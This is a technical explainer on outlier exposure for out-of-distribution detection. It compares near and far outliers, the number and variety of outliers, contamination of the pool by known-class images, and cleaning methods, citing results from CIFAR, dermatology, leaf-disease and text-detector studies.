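Using outliers closer in content to the known classes can make detection worse on some inputs. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in the loss, detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs but became slightly worse on inputs such as noise. In a more recent example, Wan and colleagues took their outliers for CIFAR from TIN-597, whose object categories resemble the CIFAR classes more than digits, textures or scenes do.

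| Known classes | Test inputs | FPR95 without outliers (%) | FPR95 with OE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 48.17 | 19.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 31.72 | 13.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 54.80 | 30.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 58.70 | 54.82 |

On CIFAR-100, OE greatly reduced errors on near-OOD inputs, some of which share a source with the outliers, but hardly affected errors on far-OOD inputs (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes). The far-OOD result depends on the network, since the table's figures are for a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet trained with OE had a far-OOD FPR95 of 36.30%. Still, a team can't assume that a classifier trained to reject unfamiliar animals and vehicles will also reject a handwritten digit.

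### Changing the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier

Mukhoti and colleagues compared outliers at different distances more directly. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, using house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 or generated images as outliers, and tested them on Tiny ImageNet, which they had not used as outliers in training.

They generated the images with a GAN and added two terms to its usual loss. One rewarded images whose features in a pretrained network resembled those of CIFAR-100 images. The other rewarded images on which six CIFAR-100 classifiers disagreed. They then discarded images with a disagreement score below 0.4, which might show a known class, or above 0.8, which were too unlike the known data. When they applied the method to ImageNet, the remaining images contained oddly arranged patches of real classes but no recognisable object.

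| Outliers | AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 (%) | AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52 | 81.84 |
| SVHN | 80.02 | 82.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.11 | 82.98 |
| Generated images | 84.40 | 85.63 |

Closer outliers gave better detection for both networks, though the size of the gains varied between them. CIFAR-10 was almost as good as the generated images for the ResNet-50, but barely better than house numbers for the Wide ResNet. The ResNet-50's AUROC without outliers is identical to its classification accuracy, 79.52%, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The Wide ResNet figures don't have this problem and show the same order.

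The generated images also helped with inputs far from the known classes. On house numbers, they raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 80.97% to 87.02%, compared with 82.97% for CIFAR-10 outliers. Classification accuracy fell by less than a point. Generated outliers did better here than in the 2018 GAN experiment, perhaps because the newer method controls appearance and content separately.

However, the collections differed in variety as well as closeness. SVHN contains ten digits and CIFAR-10 contains ten kinds of object, while the generated images draw on a hundred classes, so their variety may partly explain their better results. The comparison also lacks a large, varied set of real photographs, which most teams would use. It is good evidence against using a narrow, distant collection such as SVHN's house numbers, but it doesn't show that generated lookalikes work better than a broad pool of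 real photographs.

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* has a similar difficulty. It divides its OOD sources into near and far groups, and the near group often has fewer datasets and examples. A difference in results between training on near and far outliers could therefore come from the amount of data rather than closeness.

### Specialised tasks

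Generic photographs might be too easy as outliers for a specialised classifier. A network that distinguishes rashes can reject a picture of a bridge because the picture contains no skin, and learn nothing about unfamiliar rashes. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions of a near-OOD task. It uses this argument to motivate a method that needs no outlier collection, but doesn't test the argument by comparing collections.

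The plant-disease evaluation in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* is a partial test. Its known data is 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four for diseases and one for healthy leaves. The outliers are 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel its images. The table gives the share of each test set that the detector wrongly accepted.

| Detector | Trains on outliers | FPR95 on cars (%) | FPR95 on textures (%) | FPR95 on flowers (%) |
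|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | No | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | No | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| OE | Yes | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy margin | Yes | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| Outlier class | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

For this task, how well generic photographs taught a leaf classifier to reject flowers depended heavily on the training target. With the same photographs, the energy margin cut the errors on flowers to a quarter of OE's, and the outlier class nearly eliminated them. A team that tried only OE might have concluded that the photographs were unsuitable. The study never changed the outliers, so it can't show whether pictures of other plants would have worked better.

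The near-perfect results for the outlier class also call for some caution, because all the leaf photographs come from one orchard dataset, while the outliers and the test images come from other collections. The network may have learned to recognise the look of the orchard photographs, which would be enough to reject cars, textures and flowers. An unfamiliar disease on an apple leaf photographed in the same orchard would be a much harder test, but the study doesn't include one.

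Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, trained a classifier on the 26 most common skin conditions in a set of 14,427 patient cases. They treated the other 199 conditions as unfamiliar, using 68 as training outliers, 66 for validation and 65 for testing. No rare condition appeared in more than one group, so the classifier couldn't do well by memorising particular diseases. The training outliers were close to both the known classes and the test inputs, since all were skin conditions photographed in the same clinics.

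| Training | AUROC on unseen conditions (%) | Accuracy on known conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| OE | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| One outlier class | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| One class for each of the 68 outlier conditions | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| The same 68 classes with a grouped loss | 79.4 | 74.0 |

Even with outliers this close, plain OE gained less than a point. Most of the improvement came from giving the outliers a better target. The grouped loss, which Roy and colleagues call hierarchical outlier detection, is

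loss = −log p(correct condition) + λ × [−log p(correct group)]

The two groups are "known" and "outlier", and the probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its conditions. At test time, the score is the probability of the outlier group. An unseen disease may not resemble any one training outlier, but if the network gives each of the 68 outlier conditions a probability of 0.01, the group still gets 0.68. The weight λ has to be small. The loss gave the best AUROC at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 1, AUROC fell to 71.3% and accuracy to 50.5%.

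The dermatology study shows that close outliers are usable even in small numbers, since the 68 rare conditions came to only 1,111 cases. It didn't include generic photographs as outliers, so a clinic can't use it to judge how much rare conditions help compared with images that are free to download. Roy and colleagues add that their setup may underestimate performance in practice, because a deployed classifier will sometimes meet a rare condition that it saw as an outlier in training.

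### Outliers with no related known class

The outliers' distance from the known classes matters more for some training targets than for others. Plain OE uses the same uniform target whatever the distance, but AOE, Wan and colleagues' method that smooths the network's own predictions, depends on the outliers having something in common with the known classes.

AOE computes an outlier's training target by dividing its logits by a temperature T, which is learned during training, and applying softmax. Suppose the known classes are truck, cat and dog, and T is 3. A school bus with logits of 4, 1 and 1 gets a target of about 0.58 for truck and 0.21 for each animal. An apron with logits of 1.2, 1 and 1 gets about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.33, which is nearly uniform, so AOE has almost the same effect as OE for the apron.

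Wan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and warn that AOE's advantage over OE may shrink when the training outliers are far from the known label space. A team with only distant outliers therefore has less reason to choose AOE, whatever inputs it expects to face. AOE can help detect both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100, its joint-training version lowered FPR95 from 30.73% to 30.09% on near-OOD inputs and from 54.82% to 46.12% on far-OOD inputs.

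### Matching outliers to the expected inputs

None of these experiments varied the two distances independently, so any rule for choosing between near and distant outliers is partly a judgement. The most defensible rule is to always match the outliers' appearance to the known data, and to choose their content to suit the inputs the system is likely to receive.

If most unfamiliar inputs will be unrelated to the task, such as accidental uploads to a leaf-disease app, a broad generic pool is the right starting point. Training with an energy margin or an outlier class is worth trying before paying to collect images closer to the known classes.

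If the serious errors will come from categories closely related to the known classes, such as a rare rash that the classifier mistakes for eczema, the team should hold out rare or similar categories from its own data as outliers. It should use different held-out categories for training, validation and testing, as Roy and colleagues did. Outliers must not belong to any of the known classes, so in a field like dermatology an expert may have to check the ones closest to those classes.

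Many systems will receive both near and far outliers, often in proportions that a team can't predict. The team can then add its close outliers to a generic pool and tune the mixture on two validation sets, one near and one far. It should report the two results separately, because an average could hide the kind of failure that Wan and colleagues found on CIFAR-100.

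## Deciding how many outliers to use and how many kinds

The size of an outlier dataset can mean four different things:

- the pool, which is every example the team could draw from
- the training outliers, which are the distinct examples the network actually sees
- the number of outliers in each batch, the small group of examples that the network processes in one training step
- the number of categories the examples cover.

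When Ming and colleagues tested POEM, for example, they used ImageNet-RC, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. For each pass over the known data, POEM drew 400,000 candidates at random and kept 50,000. Each training batch then combined 64 of these with 64 known images.

These four quantities have different effects. Using more outliers per batch gives a steadier estimate of the outlier loss, but it doesn't give outliers more weight in OE, because the loss averages over them and λ sets the weight of that average. Adding 10,000 dog photographs to a pool that already contains dogs makes the pool larger without adding a category. Published tests often change two of the quantities at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the result.

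### The 2018 tests of variety

Hendrycks and colleagues reported the results of their main test of variety as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. AUPR is roughly the average precision as recall rises from zero to 100%.

To calculate AUPR for the earlier example of twenty known images and five OOD images, we flag the images in order from the lowest top probability. The first three are all OOD, so precision is 100% at each. The fourth OOD image comes after one known image, when precision is 4/5, and the fifth comes after ten in total, when it is 5/15. The AUPR is the average of these five values, about 83%, compared with an AUROC of 89%. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test mix, which was one in six, or about 17%, in the 2018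 experiments.

The team trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The first and last rows of the table come from their main experiments.

| Outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5 |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5 |

Ten classes gave about 60% of the improvement that Tiny Images gave, and thirty gave over 80%. Beyond fifty, further classes barely helped.

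This test doesn't separate the number of categories from the number of images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so ten full classes contain 5,000 images and fifty contain 25,000. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report holding the total fixed, so the jump between ten and thirty classes could come from more categories or more images. They also don't report whether they removed CIFAR-100 from the eight test sets they normally averaged over. If they kept it, these classifiers had trained on one of their test sources.

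In a second test, they cut Tiny Images to 50,000 examples and found a negligible loss in detection, though they give no figure. The cut was smaller in practice than the size of the full collection suggests, because their fine-tuning was so brief that it often used only about 1% of the collection, or roughly 800,000 images. The network therefore saw about one-sixteenth as many different images as it otherwise would have. If the 50,000 images were a random draw and the collection's 75,000 nouns were equally common, the smaller set would also still be varied, covering about 36,000 of those nouns.

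The two tests are more informative together than separately, because CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, drawn from Tiny Images. Using all 100 classes gave an AUPR only slightly above 85.3%, whereas 50,000 images taken directly from Tiny Images presumably gave close to 90.5%. The more varied set was therefore about five points better with the same number of images. This isn't a controlled comparison, because people checked the CIFAR-100 images by hand and the 50,000-image result has no published figure, but it supports adding new categories before adding more images.

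Ten categories of outliers aren't always enough. CIFAR-10 hardly helped as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, even though it has 50,000 training images. A classifier with a hundred known classes may need more kinds of outliers than one with ten. The animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 may also be too similar to some CIFAR-100 classes, such as pickup trucks. The comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues showed that the result also depends on the network.

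### More random outliers, or a smaller pool

Ming and colleagues tested whether training a detector on more outliers could make up for choosing them at random. They used the energy margin, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Random outliers | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard number | 19.25 | 96.68 | 5.0 |
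| Three times as many | 19.19 | 97.18 | 8.9 |

The change in FPR95 is far too small to distinguish from chance. The half-point gain in AUROC may be real, but it required 78% more training time.

This test increased the number of outliers used in training but left the pool unchanged. The standard run already used 50,000 outliers in each of 100 passes, or five million in total. If each pass drew a new sample from all of ImageNet-RC, the standard run used each image about four times on average, and tripling the number of outliers raised this to about twelve. The result is therefore good evidence against repeating images more often, but it doesn't show whether training on new images would help.

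The second test halved the pool for POEM, which selects outliers near an estimated boundary instead of sampling at random. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, AUROC fell from 99.40% to 99.29% and FPR95 rose from 2.54% to 4.23%. Ming and colleagues describe POEM as insensitive to pool size.

The claim is reasonable for AUROC but not for FPR95. With the smaller pool, the detector accepted two thirds more OOD images, and the increase of 1.69 points is three times the standard deviation of 0.56 between POEM's full-pool runs. The closest competitor with the full pool was NTOM, a simpler mining method from Chen and colleagues, with an FPR95 of 4.38%. POEM's lead over that result shrank from 1.84 points to 0.15. POEM does "remain competitive", as Ming and colleagues put it, but pool size is likely to matter to a team choosing it for its low FPR95.

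A mining method probably depends on the pool more than random sampling does. If POEM still kept 50,000 images, cutting the candidates from 400,000 to 200,000 meant keeping one in four instead of one in eight, so it had to accept images farther from the boundary. But the two tests used different known data and changed different quantities, so we can't tell from them how much greater the dependence is.

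### A handful of outliers

Some teams can collect only a few outliers. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested how much a few outliers help when the network is strong and pretrained. They took a vision transformer, a type of image network, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, and froze it. They then trained only a simple classifier on its features, with 100 outputs for the known classes and ten for the CIFAR-10 classes, which served as outliers. They scored each image by summing its probabilities for the 100 known classes.

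With one image per outlier class, the known images outnumber the outliers by 5,000 to one. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated each outlier about 500 times, to match the 500 images in each known class. The table compares this network with a version they didn't fine-tune on CIFAR-100.

| Outliers per class | Total outliers | AUROC without fine-tuning (%) | AUROC with fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
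| 1 | 10 | 88.73 | 98.70 |
| 2 | 20 | 92.94 | 99.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 93.25 | 99.16 |
| 10 | 100 | 95.73 | 99.46 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 97.70 | 99.67 |

Without any outliers, the fine-tuned network reached 96.23% when it scored each image by its distance from the known classes in feature space. Ten outlier images therefore removed about two thirds of the remaining error, and the next 990 removed most of the rest. The features mattered more than the number of outliers, since the network without fine-tuning needed more than 100 outlier images to match the fine-tuned one with none.

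These few examples came from the same ten classes as the test OOD images. If the features place all cars close together, the classifier can learn from one picture of a car where other cars are likely to fall. The experiment measures how quickly a detector learns to reject kinds of input the team already knows about, and doesn't show that ten images would help with a class outside those ten.

The setting is still realistic for some systems. Fort and colleagues have in mind a team that finds an unfamiliar input after deployment and adds it to the training data to catch similar ones. A leaf-disease app that keeps receiving photographs of hands could use the method directly.

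They repeated the test on DNA, with a classifier of ten groups of bacteria and sequences of 250 letters. Adding between 1 and 100 examples from each of 60 unfamiliar groups raised AUROC from 76.73% to 88.48%. These examples also came from the test groups. The dataset has another 60 groups, discovered between 2011 and 2016, set aside for validation. Training on a few of those and testing on the groups discovered later would have shown whether a small set of outliers helps detect new kinds of bacteria.

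Fort and colleagues even tried using no outlier images. They gave CLIP, an image-text model, the names of the known and outlier classes, and measured how much of the probability for each image went to the known names. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, AUROC was 69.49% with only the known names and 94.68% with both lists. Again, the outlier names were exactly those of the outlier test classes. This method takes little effort to try if a team can name likely outlier classes, but its list will omit any classes it hasn't thought of.

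*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski et al., 2022) tested small sets of generic outliers on detectors that each learned a single class and had to reject all others. Relatively few random natural images were enough to beat the best earlier results on an ImageNet benchmark, and one well-chosen image gave an AUROC of 79.3%. These results are stronger evidence of generalisation than the CIFAR-10 test, because random images aren't samples of the classes that the detector must reject. But a team picking its one image at random shouldn't expect to reach 79.3%, and results from detectors with one known class are hard to apply to a classifier with a hundred.

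### Detectors that scale with the number of outliers

*AP-OOD* (February 2026) describes a text detector designed to work with any number of outliers, including none. It keeps the language model frozen and learns a squared distance, d², between a passage and the known text. With N known passages and N′ outliers, it minimises

loss = [sum over known text of d² − λ × sum over outliers of log(1 − exp(−d²))] / (N + N′)

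The first sum pulls known text towards a distance of zero, and the second pushes outliers away. An outlier with d² = 0.1 contributes about 2.35 before weighting, while one with d² = 3 contributes only 0.05, so the loss concentrates on outliers that are still close to zero. The outliers' total weight also grows with their number, because both sums have the same denominator. But in plain OE, ten outliers have the same total weight as a million. With no outliers, the method drops the second sum and adds a term that stops the distance from shrinking to zero everywhere.

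The main test used a model that summarises BBC news articles. The detector trained on 100,000 known passages and between 0 and 10,000 outliers from C4. The test text came from other datasets, although C4 is a broad web collection and may include similar news articles. AUROC rose as the number of outliers grew, and the detector beat its three competitors at every number tested.

The number of outliers needed depended on the test inputs. For Reddit posts and casual dialogues, most methods were nearly perfect with eight outliers. News articles from other publishers are more similar to the known text, and a larger set of outliers helped the detector more on them. The competing method relative Mahalanobis couldn't run with fewer than 1,024 outliers, because it has to invert a covariance matrix that smaller sets can't determine.

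A second test used an English-to-French translation model, with 100,000 outliers from ParaCrawl, another web collection. The table compares the detector with no training outliers and with the largest set for each task.

| Task | Test text | FPR95 without outliers (%) | FPR95 with outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | CNN and Daily Mail | 12.88 | 0.05 |
| Summarising | Other news publishers | 5.78 | 0.39 |
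| Translation | Koran | 91.07 | 11.63 |
| Translation | Film and TV subtitles | 66.35 | 29.25 |
| Translation | Legal | 89.19 | 95.91 |
| Translation | Medical | 61.55 | 79.79 |

With a hundred thousand outliers, average FPR95 across all eight translation test sets fell from 75.25% to 49.40%, but the detector became worse on legal and medical text. *AP-OOD* acknowledges that the choice of outliers is crucial because it shapes the boundary.

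The results without outliers also slightly overstate performance, because the experimenters still used a validation set of outliers to choose the detector's settings. A team with no outliers would have to choose those settings another way.

### Drawing a learning curve before collecting more

A team can estimate whether more outliers would help its classifier by training on subsets of the outliers it already has. It can't look up how many its own classifier needs in published work.

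1. Set aside near and far validation sets, with categories that don't occur in the pool. Make them as large as possible. With 1,000 inputs and a true FPR95 of 5%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.
2. Draw random subsets of the pool, each four times as large as the last and containing it, such as 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 outliers. Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the number, so smaller steps may be hard to see.
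3. Train a detector on each subset. Keep the network, loss, λ, number of training steps and outliers per batch the same. Add a run with no outliers but the same extra training on known data, because further training can improve detection by itself.
4. Repeat everything with three to five different draws, and plot FPR95 and AUROC against the number of outliers, separately for near and far inputs.
5. Draw a second curve with the number of images fixed and the number of categories varied. For example, 10,000 images could be 1,000 from each of 10 categories, 100 from each of 100, or 10 from each of 1,000. If the pool has no labels, clusters of similar images can stand in for categories.

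If the first curve is flat over its last two steps, meaning it changes by less than the spread between draws, more images from the same source probably won't help. If the second curve is still rising, the team should look for new categories. If both are flat and errors are still high, a different source or training target is a better use of the budget.

A team that plans to mine its outliers should redraw the first curve with mining on, varying the number of candidates while keeping the number selected fixed, because a curve that is flat for random sampling may still be rising for a method like POEM.

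## Removing known-class images from the pool

A larger pool brings in more images of the known classes as well as new categories. Search engines mostly return photographs of common things, which are also what people mostly train classifiers to recognise. The two CIFAR datasets certainly overlap with Tiny Images, the collection they were drawn from. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes how the makers of CIFAR-10 paid students to label images from Tiny Images. They needed only 60,000 images and left others of the same classes in the collection.

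The number of known-class images left in the pool depends on how broadly one interprets the class names. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) reports 426,500 images filed under CIFAR-10's own search terms. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) included every WordNet term beneath a class name and found about 2 million. These counts are between 0.5% and 2.5% of Tiny Images, though some images don't show what they are filed under. Half of the 2 million are filed under "dog", and only about 50,000 under "deer" or "frog".

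### What known-class images do to the classifier

Suppose the network can't tell the dogs in the pool from the dogs in the known data. Both terms of the OE loss then act on the same kind of image, and the probability of "dog" that minimises the total is

p = (a + b/K) / (a + b)

Here a is the share of the known data that shows dogs, and b is λ times the share of the pool that shows dogs. In CIFAR-10, a is 0.10. If 1.26% of the pool shows dogs and λ is 0.5, b is 0.0063 and p is about 0.95. For frogs, p stays above 0.99. The classifier becomes less confident on dogs even though it classifies them correctly, and the detector will reject more dogs than frogs. If dogs made up a tenth of the pool, p would fall to 0.70.

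Known-class images also have a disproportionate effect on training, because OE pushes the top logit down harder when the network is more confident. With ten classes, the gradient on the top logit is 0.89 for a dog image classified with 0.99 confidence, but only 0.20 for an outlier at 0.30. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) checked this on a trained CIFAR-10 classifier in *Taylor Outlier Exposure* and found that the outlier loss was generally higher on CIFAR-10 images than on images from TI-300K.

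Known-class images in the pool can also lower classification accuracy. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR classifiers with all 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet as outliers, including six breeds of dog. Accuracy fell from 94.94% to 91.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.65% to 70.49% on CIFAR-100. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, which also overlaps more with Tiny ImageNet. About 25% of Tiny ImageNet's test images show a CIFAR-100 class, compared with about 12% for CIFAR-10. But Yang and colleagues didn't train on a cleaned version of the pool, so its other images may have caused part of the drop.

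### Copies, near-duplicates and other pictures of the same class

Barz and Denzler, in *Do we train on test data?*, searched the CIFAR training sets for copies of test images and sorted what they found into three types:

- **Exact duplicates** agree in almost every pixel.
- **Near-duplicates** come from the same camera shot, but someone has shifted, rescaled or recoloured one of them.
- **Very similar images** are different pictures that a viewer can tell apart only at a second glance.

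One study found 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 that had a duplicate in the training set. Most were near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so a search for identical pixels would have missed all 286.

When dogs are a known class, ordinary photographs of different dogs are a much larger problem for an outlier pool than duplicates are. They do the same harm when the classifier trains on them as outliers.

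The usual method removes only exact copies. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the Tiny Images examples that appear in the CIFAR datasets, which is at most 120,000 images. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages* does the same by drawing another random image whenever it draws one that belongs to CIFAR. Neither removes a recoloured copy elsewhere in the collection, or the hundreds of thousands of other images filed under the names of the CIFAR classes.

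### Cleaning a pool

A team can work from the cheapest check to the most expensive.

1. **Exclude overlapping labels.** Find each known class in the pool's label hierarchy and drop it with everything beneath it. Labels won't catch everything. When Yang and colleagues relabelled several test sets, they had to go through the remaining images by hand after removing the matching classes, and one of the hidden images was a dog in a bucket.

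2. **Search for near neighbours in feature space.** Barz and Denzler trained a small network on the known data and compared images by the features from its last pooling layer. To clean a pool, find the nearest known image for every pool image and sort the pairs by distance. Raw pixels are a poor substitute. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) removed every Tiny Images picture within a fixed pixel distance of a CIFAR-10 test image, which left 65.8 million of the 79.3 million. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* did the same with GIST, a numerical summary of an image's layout, and lost only about a million. The pixel rule removed over 1,300 images for each test image, and most of those can't have been copies.

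3. **Inspect the closest pairs by hand.** Barz and Denzler tried a distance threshold in their thinking but rejected it, because it would flag too many innocent pairs. Their annotator instead looked at pairs in order of distance and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. That rule is rather loose, since 20 misses in a row are compatible with a match in one of every seven pairs. The annotator of an outlier pool should also ask whether the image shows a known class, and not just whether it copies its neighbour.

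4. **Estimate the remaining rate.** Label a random sample of the cleaned pool. If 1,000 images include no known classes, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean 900 images in a pool of 300,000. If they include five, the rate is probably between 0.2% and 1.2%. Count each class separately, because contamination is uneven. A team that mines its outliers should also sample the selected ones, since mining favours images that resemble known classes (ATOM has a setting for skipping the hardest).

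### How much contamination OE tolerates

Fukuda and Aizawa measured the effect of contamination by adding known amounts of it. They split the CIFAR training images in half, trained on one half with labels, and mixed the other images into TI-300K as if they were outliers. They compared plain OE with TaylorOE, a modified loss meant to ignore the added images.

A confidently recognised image has a large OE loss because −ln p is large for each of its near-zero probabilities. TaylorOE keeps only the first t terms of the Taylor series of −ln p around p = 1:

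−ln p ≈ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)ᵗ/t

The factorials in the paper's denominators are probably a misprint. With them, the sum would approach a different function and would barely change between t = 30 and t = 300, the range searched in the experiments.

Truncating the series after t terms multiplies each class's contribution to the gradient by 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. At t = 30, this factor is 0.003 for a probability of 0.0001 and 0.79 for a probability of 0.05. If a known image has nine of its ten probabilities at 0.0001, the gradient on its top logit falls from 0.90 to about 0.003, so the image hardly affects training. For an outlier that the model is less certain about, with nine probabilities at 0.05, the gradient falls only from 0.45 to 0.34.

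The table gives FPR95 averaged over six test sets and five runs. Without any outliers, it was 33.35% on CIFAR-10 and 74.67% on CIFAR-100.

| Known-class share of the pool (%) | OE, CIFAR-10 (%) | TaylorOE, CIFAR-10 (%) | OE, CIFAR-100 (%) | TaylorOE, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 50.14 | 41.48 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 4.46 | 50.54 | 42.08 |
| 25 | 5.21 | 4.91 | 52.54 | 42.65 |
| 50 | 6.63 | 5.22 | 57.78 | 42.83 |
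| 90 | 16.76 | 8.67 | 78.01 | 50.85 |
| 95 | 28.06 | 11.38 | 82.28 | 61.29 |

Light contamination does little harm to plain OE. When a tenth of the pool showed known classes, FPR95 rose by less than half a point on either dataset. Leftover CIFAR-100 images therefore seem unlikely to explain why Tiny Images did about 31 points worse than ImageNet-RC in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. At 90% contamination and above, OE on CIFAR-100 was worse than using no outliers.

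Part of the decline comes from having fewer real outliers. Each batch held 128 pool images, so at 95% contamination only about six were outliers. The planted images were also spread evenly over the classes, unlike the dogs in Tiny Images. Fukuda and Aizawa report only detection results, so readers can't tell from the table whether accuracy fell as it did for Yang and colleagues.

TaylorOE helped most where contamination was heavy, but on CIFAR-100 it also beat OE by almost nine points with the clean pool. Tolerance of known images can't fully explain that gain unless TI-300K contains more of them than its compilers believed. One drawback of the method is that the best t depends on the contamination rate and the number of classes. On CIFAR-100 it was 300, the largest value tried. Another is that TaylorOE can't distinguish a known image from an outlier that the classifier confidently mistakes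 for one, so it reduces the influence of some of the most useful outliers. When Fukuda and Aizawa combined it with a method that creates harder outliers, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 45.48% to 47.64%.

### Sorting the pool during training

Yang and colleagues left known-class images in the pool of their semantically coherent (SCOOD) benchmark. They also relabelled the test images by content, so an ImageNet dog counts as known for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and rejecting it is an error.

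Unsupervised dual grouping (UDG) sorts the pool again in every pass over the data. It runs all the known and pool images through the network and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide their features into 1,000 groups for CIFAR-10 or 2,000 for CIFAR-100. If images labelled with one class make up more than 80% of a group, UDG gives that label to the pool images in the group and trains on them as known data. For example, if a group contains 85 labelled horses and 15 pool images, UDG labels those 15 as horses, but if it contains 70 labelled horses and 30 pool images, the 30 stay outliers. The network also has a second output, which learns to predict each image's group.

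On CIFAR-10, adding the filter to OE lowered FPR95 from 50.53% to 40.93%, and predicting the groups lowered it to 36.22%. The 80% rule only works if the labelled images greatly outnumber the pool's images of the same class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 labelled training images of dogs, while Tiny Images has about a million images filed under "dog", so hardly any group of dog images could pass the 80% rule.

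*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (December 2025) replaces the clusters with two energy thresholds. Its method, PSA, first trains a network for 30 passes over the labelled data and records each labelled image's negative energy, a score for how familiar the image looks to the network. A pool image that scores higher than 90% of the labelled images gets the network's predicted label. For CIFAR-10, a pool image that scores below the 30th percentile becomes an outlier. PSA discards the images between the two thresholds, then trains a second time on the final selection.

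The table compares these methods on the benchmark. Accuracy covers the known-class images in all six test sets, including the relabelled ones. ET-OOD is a clustering method from 2023 that succeeded UDG.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | FPR95, CIFAR-100 (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 58.27 | 94.42 | 81.45 | 75.53 |
| OE | 50.53 | 91.29 | 80.06 | 69.51 |
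| UDG | 36.22 | 92.28 | 75.45 | 67.38 |
| ET-OOD | 22.79 | 93.65 | 76.90 | 70.84 |
| PSA | 13.06 | 94.45 | 60.37 | 72.98 |

UDG recovered some of the accuracy that OE lost on CIFAR-10 but lost more than OE on CIFAR-100. PSA had the best detection on both, although its lead is partly due to a better training recipe. A CIFAR-10 network trained with that recipe and no pool had an FPR95 of 46.03%, lower than the OE result in the table.

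ET-OOD sorts every pool image as either known or outlier, and its counts at the end of training on CIFAR-10 imply that about 10,800 of the 100,000 pool images show a known class. By the same arithmetic, PSA still treats about 6,400 of these as outliers. But PSA is much better than ET-OOD at avoiding the opposite mistake, adding outliers to the known classes. Only 14% of the images that ET-OOD added belonged there, so it trained the network to treat some 14,000 outliers as known. For PSA, 80% belonged there and fewer than 500 did not. A team that sorts its pool automatically should probably worry more about mislabelling outliers as known than about missing a few known-class images.

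### The cost of strict filtering

If dogs are a known class, a strict filter removes wolves along with dogs. The outliers that look most like dogs teach the network the most about the boundary of the dog class, but a similarity threshold can't separate them from real dogs. For example, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* trained a classifier to find CIFAR-like pictures in Tiny Images and kept the 50,000 highest-confidence images for each class. The paper acknowledges that not all of these were relevant to CIFAR-10. A team that used the same classifier to remove known-class images from a pool would have discarded those outliers too.

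PSA's results at different outlier thresholds give some idea of how much strict filtering can hurt detection. At its strictest setting, PSA keeps a pool image as an outlier only if it looks less familiar than every labelled image. FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 49.07% at this setting, no better than with no pool. It fell to 23.93% when the threshold rose to the 2nd percentile of the labelled images and to 13.69% at the 10th, and changed little after that. The stricter settings also leave fewer outliers to train on, so the loss of hard outliers may not explain the whole difference.

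Plain OE can tolerate a few percent of contamination with little loss in detection performance, so a team cleaning by hand can use a loose automatic filter that removes only images with matching labels and obvious copies. The team should spend its inspection time on borderline images, where a person can, for example, keep wolves and remove dogs if dogs are a known class.

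## Mining hard outliers by the detector's own score

Wolf images in the outlier pool help a dog classifier only if it trains on them often enough. With random sampling, most of each batch soon consists of images that the detector already rejects with near certainty. Outlier mining scores the pool with the current detector and trains on the images that still score as likely inliers.

### Why easy outliers stop helping

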